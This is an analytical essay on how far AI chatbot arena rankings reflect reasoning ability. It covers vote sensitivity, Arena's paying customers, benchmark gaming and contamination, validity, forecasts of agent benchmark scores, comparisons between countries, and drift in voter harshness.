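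Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, examined how few votes can decide first place. Removing two of 57,477 votes swapped the first and second models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those two votes, one of these versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The paper also cites research in which a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million changed the top rankings.

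Huang, Shen and colleagues got this result by searching for the most influential votes, and the two leading models were nearly tied to begin with. Swapping those two would hardly affect a correlation across 64 models, though it would change which company could claim to be first.

The same method needed 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the leader on MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Better questions and judges may explain some of that stability. But MT-bench compared only six models, and a larger gap between the top two would also make the leader harder to change.

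### An arena paid by the companies it ranks

Arena now earns its money from many of the companies on its leaderboard. In September 2025 it began selling detailed analyses of how models perform with its visitors. By June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, more than three times the December figure, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*.

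LMArena's investors are mostly not AI developers, so its conflict of interest comes mainly from sales. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) names venture capital firms and the University of California's investment arm as investors, but no AI developers.

Arena's founders discussed the problem in a TechCrunch podcast episode (2026), and "structural neutrality" appears in the episode's description as part of their answer. They also argue that people can't game an arena the way they might game a fixed test. Arena says in its written policy that its ranking code is public and that outsiders can check the leaderboard against the data it releases.

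These are reasonable safeguards against a company buying a better rating, and none of the critics cited here has shown that paying customers get one. But a developer can still use accurate, detailed reports about what voters like to build a model they like, whether or not it reasons better. Constantin reports that Arena's revenue depends on how much its customers use the service, so Arena could lose money if it limited private testing as strictly as Singh and colleagues proposed and the limit covered paid evaluations.

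### Benchmarks are gamed too

Developers also compete for benchmark scores, and the questions in a fixed test can leak into a model's training data, a problem that an arena mostly avoids. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of a test and can solve 60% of the rest. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60%, or 68%, and rank above a model that solves 65% without having memorised any answers.

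A developer can also change how it runs a test. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) describes a dispute over SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran the test on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter says OpenAI had altered the test in a way that "could perhaps be justified" but made comparisons with other models meaningless.

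If some developers chase votes and others chase benchmark scores, both measures will partly reflect differences unrelated to reasoning. If these differences added variation with a standard deviation half that of the original measure, a correlation of 0.8 would fall to about 0.72 if one measure were affected and to 0.64 if both were.

Gaming can also strengthen a correlation. A large company may have the arena data to tune its models for voters and the staff to tune them for well-known benchmarks. Its models would then rise in both rankings, and the rankings would agree more closely even if the models reasoned no better.

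## What an arena rank can and cannot show about capability

Researchers, journalists and customers often use arena ratings as a capability proxy, a substitute for directly testing what a model can do. Whether this is reasonable depends on the use. Ratings can help forecast how capable next year's models will be, but they can still be a poor way to choose between the two best models available now.

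### Four kinds of validity

Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish a test's reliability (whether it gives consistent results) from its validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure). An arena ranking based on millions of votes can be very reliable without being a valid measure of reasoning.

Construct validity is the overall question of whether a score reflects the quality people take it to measure. Convergent validity means the score correlates with other measures of the same quality, and discriminant validity means it correlates less with measures of different qualities. Predictive validity means the score predicts an outside result, such as how well a model does a job.

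Suppose a teacher tests arithmetic with word problems. If the scores correlate with those from another arithmetic test, that is convergent evidence that the word problems measure arithmetic. But if they correlate just as strongly with scores from a reading test, the word problems may mostly measure reading.

The correlation of 0.825 between arena rank and syllogism accuracy is convergent evidence that the rank reflects reasoning. To show that it measures reasoning in particular, researchers would also need to find that it correlates less with other things, such as answer length or general knowledge. Poddar and colleagues compared arena rank only with syllogism accuracy. In the experiment with ten models trained from one base model, arena ratings followed answer length slightly more closely than benchmark progress, the opposite of what this test requires. The French arena's results were a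 little closer to what it requires, since ratings there followed science scores more closely than heavy formatting.

Discriminant validity, which means that a measure tracks one ability rather than others, is hard to show for any measure of chatbots because stronger models tend to be better at nearly everything. Even benchmarks only narrowly show it. Epoch AI found that benchmark scores correlate nearly as strongly across subjects as within a subject.

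### From a correlation to a choice between two models

A correlation is easier to use as the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one with the better arena rank also reasons more accurately. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, that chance is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

Here *r* is Pearson's correlation. A Spearman correlation, ρ, must first be converted with *r* = 2 sin(πρ/6), which turns 0.825 into 0.837. That gives a chance of about 82%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In the earlier example, range restriction reduced a correlation of 0.8 to 0.37, which gives a chance of only about 62%.

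The formula fits real scores fairly well. In one of Gutierrez and colleagues' tests, ρ was 0.707 and 77.8% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 76% from the formula. In another, ρ was 0.368 and 61.8% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 62.5% from the formula.

The 14 models in the syllogism study form 91 pairs, and in 76 of them (84%) the model ranked better in the November 2026 arena order was also more accurate. Nine of the 15 exceptions involve GPT-OSS-20B. But among the six most accurate models, the better-ranked model was more accurate in only 7 of 15 pairs, about what chance would produce.

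The chance also depends on how far apart the two ratings are. If the gap is *d* standard deviations, it is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{r\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Take a leaderboard where ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points and *r* is 0.837. A model with a 200-point lead is the more accurate one about 98% of the time, and a model with a 100-point lead about 86%. With a lead of 26 points, the gap between first and tenth place on Arena in late November, the figure is 61%. Even that is probably too high if votes follow accuracy less closely among the leading models.

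### Forecasting what agents will do

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used arena ratings to forecast how well AI agents would do on tasks such as fixing software. They fitted a straight line to predict the best models' ratings from release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark scores from ratings. They chose ratings partly because almost every leading model has one, whereas companies often don't disclose how much computation they used for training.

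To check the method, they fitted it to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones on six benchmarks. The typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores from release date alone. Replacing the arena rating with a combined benchmark score reduced the error to 8.2. Arena ratings therefore seem to have improved the predictions, but these differences are uncertain because there were few leading models to test on.

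They then made two forecasts for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, one for a simple, untuned agent program and the other for the best published agents.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% in February 2026 |
| Best agent, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% in December 2025 |
| Best agent reaches 90% | Around March 2026 | 93.9% by a model announced in April 2026 |
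| Simple agent reaches 90% | January 2028 | 97.0% by September 2026 |

The February result comes from a chart that Willison reproduced, and the December result comes from *Claude 4.5 Benchmarks on Hugging Face and Industry Coding Standards* (2025). Steel.dev lists Claude Mythos's 93.9%, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives the September score.

The forecasts for the best agents were good, but those for simple agents were 23 points too low for the start of 2026 and at least 15 months too late for the 90% mark. Part of the difference may come from the agent programs, which differed from the one in the original study. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their forecasts left out gains from letting models reason for longer before they answer.

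This use of ratings only requires ratings and agent scores to keep rising together as they did in the past, even if voters can't recognise a good software engineer. The two rose roughly together for the best agents on one benchmark over about a year, but this pattern can break down when developers find a new way to improve agents that hardly affects everyday chat. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2 have almost the same arena rating but very different scores on ARC-AGI-3.

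*PACE* (2026) uses a different proxy, a selection of questions from cheaper benchmarks that require some of the same skills as the agent task. Fixing software, for example, takes planning, writing code and checking it. This is more direct than asking which chat answer people liked, since an agent also has to use tools and recover from its mistakes over many steps.

### Comparing countries and open models

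Stanford HAI uses arena ratings to compare the United States with China in *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of an annual report on AI. In March 2026, the highest-rated American model, Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1503 and the highest-rated Chinese model 1464. Stanford HAI describes this as a 2.7% lead and concludes that the gap "has effectively closed".

Expressing the lead as a percentage is meaningless because only the differences between ratings matter. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the lead to 1.6%. A 39-point gap means that the American model should win about 56% of votes between the two. In May 2023 the gap was over 300 points, according to figures in Fortune (2026), so the American model would have won about 85% or more. Chinese models have clearly closed much of the gap in arena visitors' preferences.

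Accuracy tests show a wider gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and judged it about eight months behind the leading American models. On a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, DeepSeek scored 800, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

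CAISI belongs to one of the two governments being compared, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 was three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The small arena gap and the large accuracy gap can both be accurate, because a large advantage in solving tasks may win few extra votes. Opus 4.6 had about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving a task. In the earlier example, a model that solved 90% of problems had nearly four times the odds of one that solved 70%, but it led by only 14 to 70 rating points.

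The gap also depends on the subject. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, DeepSeek was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. It was 33 points behind on abstract puzzles, 34 on translating software into another programming language and 39 on hacking challenges. A single rating can't represent a country's AI capability when its models are much further behind in some subjects than in others.

The same problem affects comparisons of open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. In March, Stanford HAI put the best closed model 49 points ahead of the best open one, enough to win about 57% of votes. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was about to become open, on 41 hacking tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never gained full control of the target program,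 while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. An arena built around everyday chat would show little of that difference.

### Choosing a model

A customer who picks a chatbot by its overall rank assumes that their questions resemble those of arena visitors and that they would judge the answers similarly. Jung and colleagues tested part of this assumption with about 136,000 votes on 53 models. Roughly 30% of the prompts were about programming and software, a far larger share than most people's questions would include.

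They sorted the prompts into 53 categories and compared the ranking in each with the overall ranking. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance, but 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. A company that wanted a model for spreadsheets could have missed all three by looking only at the overall top 20.

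Jung and colleagues also checked votes on mathematics. Two language models graded the answers, and the researchers kept the 2,143 comparisons on which the models agreed. In 23% of these, one answer was right and the other wrong. Voters chose the right answer in 74% of those cases, which is far better than chance, but the other 26% of votes went to the wrong answer or to neither.

In another 67% of the comparisons, both answers were right, and voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, which is about 38% of all the comparisons. More of the votes in this mathematics sample were therefore between two correct answers than between a correct answer and a wrong one. Those votes may be useful to customers who want clear explanations, but they mean that even a mathematics ranking partly measures how well chatbots explain their answers.

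The evidence therefore supports using an arena to draw up a shortlist, preferably from the rankings in the category closest to the intended work. To choose from the shortlist, a customer needs to try the models on their own tasks.

### How many votes separate close models

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, worked out how many votes it takes to tell two models apart. If the better model wins a share ½ + δ of the votes, leaving out ties, the number of votes needed is about

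$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of its votes, 6 percentage points more than an even split. About 731 votes would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of votes needed.

The table applies the formula to gaps in arena ratings.

| Rating gap | Expected share of votes | Votes needed |
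|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64.0% | About 130 |
| 26 points (first to tenth, late November 2026) | 53.7% | About 1,900 |
| 15 points (first to tenth, early September 2026) | 52.2% | About 5,700 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | About 12,700 |

These figures apply when voters compare the two models directly. Arena mostly compares models through shared opponents, which requires about twice as many votes per model.

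Most pairs are easier to separate. Lee examined 34 pairs of arena models with at least 200 votes each, and 26 votes would have been enough to separate the median pair. The six pairs with margins of 10 percentage points or less needed a median of about 500 votes. Lee argues that a small trial with no clear winner usually had too few votes, and doesn't show that the models are equally good.

Lee also argues that carefully chosen questions make differences between models easier to detect, because people's preferences vary less from one prompt to the next. For pairs of models that voters compared both in the arena and on MT-bench's fixed questions, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much in the arena. But the median margin was also slightly larger in the arena (0.321, compared with 0.285 on MT-bench), so these data don't clearly show an advantage for chosen questions.

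More votes make it clearer which model people prefer, but they don't make that preference a better measure of accuracy. If voters prefer a model for its tone, its rank will still reflect its tone after another million votes.

### Voters became harder to please

Comparisons across years are also difficult because the voters change as well as the models. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, so any change in the votes had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

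For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise, which was still 1.30 points a month for easy prompts in English. Returning voters became harsher over time, and people who started voting later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge each answer against the AI they have become used to. But the data don't include the prompt text, so the questions could have changed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

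A typical model from August 2024 would have been expected to score 78% against a typical model from May 2023. The share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site did not reflect this improvement. It was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

Arena ratings mostly avoid this problem because they depend on which answer wins, but they are still affected by how analysts count "both are bad" votes. Suppose the stronger of two models wins 66.5% of the votes that pick a winner, 19% of all votes are ordinary ties, and a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model. If "both are bad" votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3% of all votes, the gap between the two ratings shrinks from 76 points to 67, although neither model has changed.

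Voters' preferences were stable in 2024, which supports comparing ratings a few months apart. The evidence is weaker for comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 one, because the data end in August 2024 and few voters have seen such a pair side by side.

Chen and colleagues recommend keeping some unchanged models in an arena permanently. If "both are bad" votes rise for all of these models, the site can subtract the shared rise from other models' figures. When they tried this on 18 models, estimating the rise only from votes from other pairs, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

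### What fixed tests miss

An arena also has advantages over a fixed test. It mostly avoids leaked questions, it covers requests for advice, explanations and creative writing that have no answer key, and its ratings have no maximum for the best models to reach. Lee recommends open-ended comparisons like these for covering a wide range of realistic requests.

Accuracy on a test can also be a poor guide to usefulness. Gutierrez and colleagues cite research in which scores on MedQA, a benchmark of medical knowledge, correlated only weakly with models' performance in clinical work. A model can give the right diagnosis but explain it so badly that a patient misunderstands. Arena voters can penalise that failure, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

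An arena measures almost directly which chatbot people like best for everyday requests, and its construct validity is much stronger for this than for reasoning. The main doubt is whether the answers people like are also useful to them, because people vote within minutes, before they have followed the advice, run the code or sent the letter. An arena could check this by asking some visitors a week later whether the answer they chose had worked.
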